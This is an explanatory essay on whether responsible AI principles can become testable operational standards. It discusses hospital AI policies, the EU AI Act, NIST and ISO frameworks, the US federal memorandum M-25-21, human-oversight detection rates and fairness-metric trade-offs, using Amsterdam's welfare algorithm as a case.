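# Can responsible AI become a working standard, and what evidence would show it?

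## What would make responsible AI an operational standard and not only a policy?

Responsible AI means developing and using artificial intelligence so that it is safe, fair, transparent and accountable to the people it affects. Over the past decade, governments, companies and professional bodies have published principles for it. Many now also name working practices for putting those principles into effect, chiefly human oversight (assigning people to watch an AI system and intervene), monitoring of systems in use, and audit. An operational standard is more demanding than a principle because its requirements must be specific enough for staff to carry out in daily work and for someone else to check.

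### One hospital's sentence about accountability

In June 2026 the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) and its partner hospital system, Nebraska Medicine, put a joint AI policy into effect. UNMC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026) bars staff from putting patient data into unapproved tools and gives patients a right to request human review of decisions that AI influenced. It also requires oversight "appropriate to their level of risk" for all AI systems and states that "a qualified human remains accountable for outcomes and decisions influenced by AI".

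Suppose the hospital runs a tool that predicts which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy does not specify whether the qualified human is the nurse who sees the alert, the doctor who orders the antibiotics or the head of the department. It also does not set a number of cases to review or a minimum time for a review. Staff must review AI output before acting on it, but if the tool misses a patient, there is no alert for them to review.

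The power to stop the system is also loosely defined. A doctor can ignore one alert, but to get the tool switched off for everyone, staff must escalate the concern. An oversight committee may then suspend the tool temporarily, and other clinical, operational or executive bodies make the final decision, with no deadline. UNMC leaves the oversight expected at each level of risk to separate institutional standards, which may supply some of the missing detail. The sentence on its own could be satisfied by careful review of every case or by a signature at the end of a shift.

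Other documents written for hospitals are more specific on parts of this. Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) also has a vague oversight clause, requiring staff to validate outputs "in some cases". But it requires performance reviews at least quarterly, for the first 24 months, of any tool used in patient care, billing or employment, with a written report to the committee that approved the tool. KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), a guide from the nonprofit Kansas Health Institute, says hospitals should name a role, not just a department, for staff to call when an output looks wrong, such as "charge nurse, then CMO" (chief medical officer). It also calls for a register of every approved tool, with its risk tier, oversight owner and approval date.

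Part of the difficulty is that one organisation, the developer, usually builds the AI system and another, the deployer, uses it on real cases. (A hospital that builds its own model is both, and UNMC applies the two words to members of its own staff.) In *The Wild West of Medicine*, an interview study, clinicians agreed almost unanimously that the clinician using an AI device bears ultimate responsibility for what happens to the patient, but they were ambivalent about who should keep evaluating the device's performance. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) describes the same confusion across US health care, where it is unclear who sets the rules, who validates the models and who pays when things go wrong. If nobody measures a tool's performance, the clinician accountable for it has little evidence by which to judge it.

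### Principles came first

Sentences like UNMC's grew out of a wave of ethics guidelines published in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped the guidelines then in existence and found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016, according to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Private companies had produced 22.6% of the documents and government agencies 21.4%. No single principle appeared in all 84, but the documents converged on five: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents still differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they bound and how to implement them.

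Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that more agreement of this kind would not help much. The new principles closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, and he asked why principles have had some grip in medicine. His answer was that medicine has four things AI development lacks:

- Common aims and duties of loyalty. Doctors and patients want roughly the same thing, and the law obliges doctors to put the patient's interests first. A company's main duty runs to its shareholders.
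- A professional history. Medicine has centuries of argument about what a good doctor does, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study forced it to revise its rules.
- Proven methods for turning principles into practice, including ethics committees, accreditation and a body of precedent.
- Legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise. Expulsion from a computing society does not stop anyone from writing software.

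Without these, he thought, words such as "fairness" hide disagreements that people notice only when they have to build something. Signing a code requires nothing of a developer and improves its reputation.

Mittelstadt's argument is strong on developers, though its fourth point is slightly dated because the EU's AI Act now sets binding requirements for high-risk systems. The Nebraska case suggests another limit. The clinicians who use the sepsis tool belong to the profession Mittelstadt takes as his benchmark, with its licences, courts and duty to the patient, yet the policy still does not specify who checks what. Medicine's institutions make someone answerable after a patient is harmed, but the check that might have prevented the harm has to be designed separately.

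Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, argue that the distance between principle and practice is overstated. They object to the metaphor of a "gap" that toolkits and frameworks must "bridge" because it implies two separate, static things with a direct path between them. In the three startups where they did fieldwork, principles and practices were mixed together, and both kept changing. This criticism is fair, but responsible AI is still hard to put into practice. Ruster's own review of the field, *Responsible AI Practices*, describes the knowledge of how to do so as "immature and emerging" and lists a lack of power to act among the common barriers.

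A more practical reply is that people inside an organisation can translate the rules into practice. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, tried this at an AI startup where Jarvers was the governance officer. They took 14 requirements from the AI Act. In November 2025, eight developers and product staff spent 90 minutes comparing these with their own work, proposing ways to meet them and ranking the proposals by impact and effort.

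Some requirements matched what the team already wanted. The Act's logging rule required much the same tool that developers needed to trace customers' errors. The product already met other requirements, such as telling users they were dealing with an AI. The developers saw a third group, including technical documentation and formal risk management, as paperwork for auditors, and said the documentation had "negligible" value beyond compliance. Seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time.

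So a small firm can turn legal text into items on a work list, which weakens Mittelstadt's third point. His fourth still holds, since the list existed only because of a law. The firm was also a favorable case, because it already held two management certificates and its managers had chosen to prepare for rules that did not yet apply to its products. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the work for eight weeks and measured attitudes and plans, so their study could not show whether anyone outside the company was better off.

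### A four-part test

To count as an operational standard, a requirement should be specified, feasible, verifiable and effective. Requirements meet only some of these criteria more often than one might expect.

A requirement is *specified* if two assessors, working separately, would agree on whether an organisation meets it. UNMC's rule that staff re-evaluate models "periodically" does not meet this test. Mount Sinai's quarterly rule meets it on timing, because anyone can check whether a clinical tool has had eight reviews over 24 months. The rule is weaker on content, because the tool's own sponsor maintains the benchmarks. Legal requirements can also be poorly specified. Even after Jarvers had simplified the AI Act's requirements, one participant in the startup workshop remarked that they "could mean everything and nothing".

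A *feasible* requirement is one that ordinary institutions can meet with the resources they have. Writing a policy is fairly quick. KHI's time estimates for the header and first fifteen sections of its template total six to nine hours for one reviewer, before meetings and approvals. Small institutions struggle more with running the checks. For example, a rule might require every hospital to test each high-risk tool on its own patients before using it. Two assessors could agree on whether the hospital had run the test, an outsider could read the results, and the test would probably prevent some harm. But KHI acknowledges that many critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals in the US, lack the resources for such studies. Its fallback is to ask the vendor whether it has tested the tool on comparable populations and to record the answer, even if it is "not tested". Any hospital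 can do that, but it makes a risk visible without lowering it, unless somebody then declines to buy the tool.

*Verifiable* means that an outsider can check compliance. UNMC's rule that staff must not rely on AI output as the sole basis for a decision is sensible and reasonably clear, but an inspector cannot see how a doctor reached a decision. A doctor can easily write "AI output considered alongside clinical findings" without having done so. At the startup, the requirements that developers valued least were largely the ones that exist so that outsiders can check. Some of the resistance to verification is therefore likely to come from competent people who care about their product.

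The last part, *effective*, means that meeting the requirement reduces harm. A requirement can pass the other three tests and still fail this one. KHI's template has staff confirm, before they use a tool, that they have completed AI training. An email is enough, provided the hospital stores it centrally and can produce it in an audit. Assessors would agree on whether the record exists, any hospital can afford to keep it, and an outsider can inspect it in minutes. But the record is not evidence that the person who signed can recognise a wrong output.

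These last two parts are in tension. People who write requirements with inspection in mind will tend to choose things that are easy to count, such as signatures, meetings and completed forms, which may have little to do with harm.

### From a written policy to a better outcome

Evidence that a practice works comes in four links, each harder to obtain than the one before. The third concerns a control, meaning a concrete measure intended to prevent, detect or correct a failure. For the sepsis tool the chain would look like this:

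| Link | What the hospital could show | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A clause requiring clinicians to review the tool's risk scores | Nobody does it |
| Activity performed | Logs of who opened which score, and when | Reviewers approve the wrong scores along with the right ones |
| Control that works when tested | Reviewers catch a known share of errors that testers have planted | The errors they catch are not the ones that hurt patients, or the catch comes too late |
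| Better outcome for people | Fewer missed or mistreated cases than before | Something else that changed at the same time did the good |

The step from policy to activity is the best studied, though mostly outside AI. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, on codes of conduct at work. It found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it. For AI, even the written policy is often not public. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers the public disclosures of 2,972 companies. About 40% reported that a board or committee oversees AI, while 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Companies may have policies they do not disclose, but the difference suggests that they find it easier to announce a committee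 than a rule about the work itself.

Only a test with known errors can distinguish reviewers who check the output carefully from those who approve it without checking. Completed reviews do not show that a control works, because people can perform a review without detecting anything. This is a risk in any job that consists of approving what a computer proposes, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

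In an invented example, a hospital's tool produces 1,000 risk scores in a month, and 50 are wrong. Staff open 80% of all scores, including about 40 of the wrong ones. They recognise half of those 40 as wrong, and in perhaps five of these 20 cases the mistake would have changed the patient's treatment. The hospital can truthfully report an 80% review rate, even though the reviews protected at most five patients and 30 wrong scores went uncaught. The final count should also include the time the reviews took from other patients.

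### Symbolic compliance

An organisation can stay at the first link, or at a hollow version of the second, for years. Symbolic compliance means adopting the documents and offices that a rule requires without changing what people do. The idea goes back to the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), who used the terms "decoupling" and "ceremonial" conformity in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations keep adding departments, programmes and procedures that have little connection with daily work because these structures bring legitimacy. Society comes to regard a personnel department or a safety programme as the mark of a proper organisation, so an organisation that has one finds it easier to win support and survive, whether or not the department or programme improves its results.

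The official structure and the practical work then conflict, and the organisation copes by keeping them separate. Managers leave professionals to work unobserved. The organisation defines its goals by the kind of work it does instead of by results ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), and performance data become hard to find. Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outputs are difficult to appraise. AI oversight is a good example, because its output is the errors it prevents.

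Two features of their account matter for AI. First, decoupling can happen without fraud. They thought it ran on confidence and good faith, with people inside an organisation sincerely assuming that their colleagues were doing their jobs, so a sincere hospital is no safer from it than a cynical one. Second, inspection can also become ceremonial. They wrote that accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often take credentials and categories at face value, so an outside check is only as useful as the step it examines. Their paper offers a theory with illustrations and does not measure how common decoupling is among organisations that use AI.

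The startup in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Certification is little evidence of how well any particular product performs. One action on the list from the workshop was to communicate the certified risk management process to the development team.

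## What do current standards and laws tell an organisation to do?

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind the startup's certificate, and the US government's risk framework are both voluntary. Microsoft's internal standard binds only Microsoft. The EU's AI Act is law, and a White House memorandum binds US federal agencies. Although these five instruments differ widely in legal force, they require similar kinds of things.

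Nearly everything in current standards and laws is a process duty, a requirement to do something, such as test the tool, keep a log or assign a reviewer. A performance threshold requires a result, for example that reviewers catch at least 90% of a tool's wrong answers. An organisation can fulfil a process duty and still get terrible results. Some standards and laws require an organisation to choose its own threshold and meet it. That is still a process duty, because a firm that picks a low threshold complies as fully as one that picks a high one.

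### NIST, ISO and Microsoft

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*) in 2023. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and responsibilities. *Map* means working out what a system is for and whom it could affect. *Measure* means testing the system and tracking its risks. *Manage* means deciding what to do about those risks, which can include switching the system off. Govern applies to all of an organisation's risk management, while an organisation can apply the other three to one system at a time.

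For the hospital with the sepsis tool, this would mean naming a responsible committee, writing down which patients the tool is meant for, testing it on such patients, and deciding whether to keep it. Under the more detailed parts of the framework, organisations would also define and document how people will oversee a system, and give those affected a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. But NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist". Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, and none can pass or fail the framework. NIST is now revising it.

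An organisation can pass or fail ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation sets goals, assigns duties and reviews itself. Senior management must adopt an AI policy, assess risks to the organisation and impacts on people, run internal audits and correct what they find. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and information for users. The organisation writes a "statement of applicability" recording which controls it uses and why it has left out the rest.

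Two certified firms may therefore have different controls, and may implement a shared control differently. For example, the control on logging requires an organisation to decide at which stages it will record events. These stages must include at least the period of use, but the organisation chooses what to record.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, in the version published in 2022, sets 17 goals for the company's product teams under six principles. It goes further on oversight than the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, requiring a team to identify the people who will oversee the system and to work out how to evaluate whether they can do it. An internal office reviews the most sensitive uses. Teams also set release criteria and test against them before launch. These criteria are closer to a performance threshold than anything in the other two documents, but the team chooses the numbers,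 and the standard gives customers no right to see them.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or products and safety components under existing EU product law, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the Act's word for the developer that puts the system on the market:

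- Risk management. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. The provider fixes them.
- Accuracy. *Article 15* in the European Commission's official text requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must declare that level, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use.
- Logging. The system must record events automatically. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a reproduction of the text, has a list of minimum contents, but only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. For other systems the events need only be "relevant" to spotting risks and monitoring operation.
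- Human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
- Quality management. The provider must run a documented system of policies and procedures covering design, testing, data and record-keeping.
- Monitoring after sale. The provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs once customers are using it.

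The deployer has fewer duties than the provider. Under *Article 26* in the European Commission's text, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", monitor the system according to the instructions, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them.

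*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most cases providers may assess their own conformity if they keep extensive technical documentation. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days earlier. Systems in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, and those covered by product law have until 2 August 2028. The December 2027 deadline applies to employment tools, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system already on the market by its deadline is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly,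 although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool sold to companies in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

The Omnibus gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are to enforce the rules. It also softened some duties. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff, which was a loose requirement about a result. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission also no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that providers must still have a monitoring plan, and the Commission is to publish guidance with a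 voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### Which European standards are finished

EU product laws usually state a broad requirement and leave the technical detail to "harmonised" standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows a cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities initially assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself give a firm this presumption.

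The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the citation followed on 14 October. The standard gives providers a recognised way to meet one article of the Act, on how they run their organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect by announcing that it "changes everything". The standard gives an employer or hospital that buys the system no figure for how well the system or its reviewers should perform.

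The more technical standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, went out for formal comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. The standard on accuracy and robustness was still a working draft at the start of 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft that received a positive result at the comment stage could skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that the drafters will deal with the comments in the next version. The first version of a standard may therefore be published with known objections unresolved.

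The finished accuracy standard will probably not set an acceptable level of accuracy either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and document accuracy metrics, but to leave the acceptable level to providers and, eventually, to enforcement agencies. European standards bodies tend to avoid hard value judgements, and most fields have no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates for them to adopt.

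### The US federal memorandum and the state laws

The US rules for federal agencies' use of AI are already in effect. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, or M-25-21 for short. It gave agencies a year to document seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Such a system still counts as high-impact if a human reviews its output.

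The agency must test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor it in use, train its operators and ensure human oversight. It must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and take feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment must state the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment before an official who accepts the risk signs it.

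Under the memorandum, unlike the voluntary frameworks, an agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices. The memorandum allows two main exceptions. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary.

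The memorandum imposes a firm duty, but the practices it requires are loosely worded. An agency must switch off a system that has no human oversight, but that oversight only has to be "suitable for high-impact use cases". The memorandum creates no rights for people outside government, so a member of the public cannot sue under it. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

Three US states regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect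 at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws do not cover how a hospital or an employer should oversee a tool it has bought.

### The requirements side by side

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act (high-risk) | M-25-21 (high-impact) | Microsoft's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
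| Oversight | Process: define and document it | Process: assign roles and set rules for responsible use | Process: design for oversight, assign competent people | Process: "suitable" oversight, fail-safe where practicable | Process: name overseers, evaluate whether they can do the job |
| Monitoring | Process: monitor systems in use | Process: monitor operation | Process: provider's plan, deployer's checks | Process: testing and periodic human review, where feasible | Process: monitor and collect feedback |
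| Logging | Silent on event logs | Process: log at least during use | Process: automatic logs, kept at least six months | Silent on event logs | Silent on event logs |
| Testing | Process: choose metrics, test, document | Process: set criteria and test against them | Process: provider sets thresholds and declares accuracy | Process: test before deployment | Process: team sets release criteria and tests |
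| Appeal | Process: provide a way to appeal | Silent on appeal; outsiders can report harm | Silent on appeal; right to an explanation in some cases | Process: human review and appeal, when appropriate | Silent |
| Outside review | Process: independent assessors are one option | Process: internal audit; outside certification is optional | Process: for some products and biometric systems | Silent; the reviewer sits inside the agency | Silent; an internal office reviews sensitive uses |

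No cell in the table contains a performance threshold. The numbers that do appear are procedural, such as the six months for which deployers must keep logs. The only number in the Act's article on oversight is also procedural. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum work from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

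People may still be able to appeal a decision where a law or standard does not mention appeals. EU data protection law gives people certain rights to contest fully automated decisions, and a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may have an appeal process for reasons unrelated to the standard. Even so, the US memorandum provides for reconsideration of AI-assisted decisions more directly than the AI Act does.

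### One clause and one hiring tool

Suppose an employer in the EU uses a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to reject. From December 2027 such a tool will be high-risk. *Article 14* in the European Commission's text requires the provider to supply it in a form that enables the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
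- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse a recommendation;
- stop the system safely.

These demands are sensible, and an assessor can easily check some of them, such as whether there is a stop button and whether a recruiter can reverse a rejection. The demand for awareness of automation bias is much weaker than it looks, because a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still give in to it.

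In an invented example, two employers use the same tool, and each has 600 applicants, of whom the tool recommends rejecting 500. Employer A has one trained recruiter review the 500 rejections in one eight-hour day, which allows 58 seconds per application. Employer B has five recruiters spend two days each on them, which allows nearly ten minutes per application. If 40 of the rejections are mistakes, and A's recruiter catches 4 of them while B's recruiters catch 24, the detection rates are 10% and 60%.

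Both employers have assigned people with competence, training and authority, and can produce training records and six months of logs. The Act sets no minimum detection rate, maximum caseload or minimum time per case, and it does not specify whether the recruiter should look at rejected applications or only at the shortlist. Article 26 expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures specified by the provider.

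A regulator might still object to employer A under Article 26, which also requires the deployer to give overseers "the necessary support". Fifty-eight seconds per application is arguably not enough support, and the regulator would have a stronger case if the provider's instructions recommended a caseload. It would be harder to object under Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". That duty concerns the design of the tool, and both employers use the same one, so any design fault would apply to both. No authority has tested any of these arguments, since the duties do not apply yet.

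The regulator would also have trouble finding out about the 58 seconds. The Act requires logs for remote biometric identification to record the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. It has no such list for hiring tools, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Employer A could keep its logs for the full six months, and they might still not show how long the recruiter spent on anything.

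Before the Act passed, *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) raised a version of this problem, finding that the draft put little emphasis on what overseers are responsible for doing. Practitioners have since tried to fill in the detail. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, warns firms that an organisation chart is not an oversight control. It asks for a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. These are much better than a chart, but employer A could supply them all and still give its recruiter only one day.

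### Should the wording be this flexible?

There is good reason to leave the numbers out, because the right threshold depends on how the AI is used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of AI that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. If it only adds to what family doctors already do for everyone else, a lower standard may be enough. A single legal threshold for "medical imaging" would be too strict for one of these uses or too lax for the other.

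A badly chosen metric can also do harm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app that claimed 99.8% accuracy. If two in every thousand users of such an app have melanoma, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 99.8% of the time but catches no cancer. It would still meet a legal requirement of 99% accuracy. Requiring the program to catch a minimum share of cancers would rule it out, but a program that flagged everyone would meet that requirement.

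EU product laws state broad requirements because technology changes faster than law. Precise requirements can also cost more than the risk justifies. For example, a small firm with a low-stakes tool would waste money on oversight suited to an AI tool used in intensive care. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act as a scheme that should match the strength of each control to the severity and uncertainty of the harm.

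Employers A and B illustrate the case against vague wording. Both can comply with the same clause while one catches six times as many errors as the other, so an applicant learns very little from knowing that a firm complies. By the first part of the four-part test, Article 14 is well specified on whether a recruiter can override the tool but poorly specified on whether anyone would notice that they should. Vague wording also encourages organisations to focus on what they can document. *Article 15*, a guide to showing compliance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns part of the accuracy duty into a yes-or-no check on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A provider could answer yes even if the system were very inaccurate.

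The rules are flexible, but the Omnibus acknowledged that complying with them without standards was more burdensome than expected. It also warned of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states. Firms that do not know how much is enough may do more than the rules require or delay acting.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue persuasively that uniform thresholds cannot work for a law covering so many uses. Their argument does not rule out a regulator setting a threshold for a narrow use. The two-person rule for biometric matches is a crude attempt at this, though it sets the number of reviewers rather than how many errors they must catch. Nor does the argument justify an organisation withholding its own figure. Article 15 already requires a provider to declare its system's accuracy and the metric used, without setting a required level. Neither the AI Act nor M-25-21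 requires the organisation using the system to measure or declare what share of the system's errors the human reviewers catch.

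## Can values such as fairness be written as requirements that can be tested?

A threshold for fairness is harder to write than one for the share of errors that reviewers catch, because people disagree about what to count. Amsterdam was unusually open about this problem when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports.

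### Five steps from a value to a test

Turning "no bias" into a test takes five steps:

1. Name the harm. Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city decided that the harm to spread evenly was being investigated without good cause.
2. Choose a measure. The city chose the "false positive share", meaning the people wrongly flagged as a percentage of everyone in their group.
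3. Set a threshold. Someone has to decide how big a gap between groups is tolerable. Zero is unrealistic. If a tool wrongly flags 20% of blameless people in both of two groups, and the test covers 100 such people from each, chance alone will produce a gap of five points or more about two times in five.
4. Name the population. Amsterdam tested for bias by age, gender, nationality, ethnic background and parenthood, but corrected the model only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction made the difference larger. Some organisations cannot get this far, because they may have no data on protected groups, as Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, point out.
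5. Decide who answers for a failure. Amsterdam built the model, used it and could stop it. When an organisation buys a tool, the duty could fall on the developer or the deployer.

Statisticians can calculate the gap between groups, its margin of error and how many cases a test needs. They have no special authority to decide which harm matters most, how much of it is tolerable or who should pay for it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that even choosing the test data is partly a value judgement. A developer who balances the data by sex, and separately by ethnicity, may still have too few black women in it to detect that the system fails them.

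### Why the measures conflict

Four quantities are enough to show why the second step is contentious:

- The base rate (p) is the share of a group that really has what the tool is looking for, in this case an application that warrants investigation.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people whom the tool was right to flag.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of blameless people whom the tool flags.
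- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real problems that the tool misses.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these are tied together:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any tool that sorts people into two groups. The base rate and the false negative rate determine how many people the tool flags correctly. Precision then determines how many it flags wrongly, and dividing that number by the number of people who should not be flagged gives the false positive rate.

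Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 applicants, but the groups have different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Real problems | 500 | 200 |
| Real problems the tool finds | 400 | 160 |
| All applicants flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Blameless applicants | 500 | 800 |
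| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A blameless person in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of problems in each. The city could equalize the false positive rates by raising group B's to 20%, but the tool would then wrongly flag 160 people in that group, and its precision there would fall to 50%. If the city instead lowered group A's rate to 5% and kept precision at 80%, the tool would find only 100 of group A's 500 real problems.

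US courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County. Because the recidivism rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones, the error rates had to differ between the groups at any cut-off where a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both.

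Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three requirements: a score should mean the same thing in each group, people who have the predicted property should get the same average score in each group, and people who lack it should also get the same average score in each group. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the property is equally common in each group. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the tool with a panel of caseworkers would not avoid the conflict.

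### What the conflict leaves open

Except in special cases, these results rule out equality on all the measures at once. A city can still choose one measure, publish the choice and test against it.

These results also leave some room for compromise. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three fairness conditions only if the data are close to one of the two exceptions, but in practice "close" can be fairly loose. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers found plenty of models with small disparities on several supposedly incompatible measures. Chouldechova's formula helps to explain this. If two groups have base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool could have precision of 82% and 78%, false negative rates of 22.5% and 18%, and false positive rates of about 18% and 15%, with no gap on these measures larger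 than five points. If the base rates were 50% and 20%, five-point gaps in precision and false negative rates, around the same averages, would still leave a gap of about ten points in false positive rates. How much the conflict matters therefore depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are, and an organisation can calculate that before it promises anything.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal precision can also coexist if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. This is little help to a city testing a model on last year's applications, because the base rates in that data are already fixed.

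Which group Amsterdam's first model appeared to treat worse depended on the measure. The model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. A blameless non-Dutch applicant had a 44% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong about 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch. An organisation allowed to choose its measure after seeing these results could have reported that the model, if anything, treated Dutch people worse.

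The city had chosen its measure because of the harm to applicants, and the model failed it. Developers then reweighted the training data, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction: the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. The city shelved the model that November. This is only one case, and the city might have dropped the model anyway because it performed poorly, but it shows that a public body can turn fairness into a test that its own system can fail.

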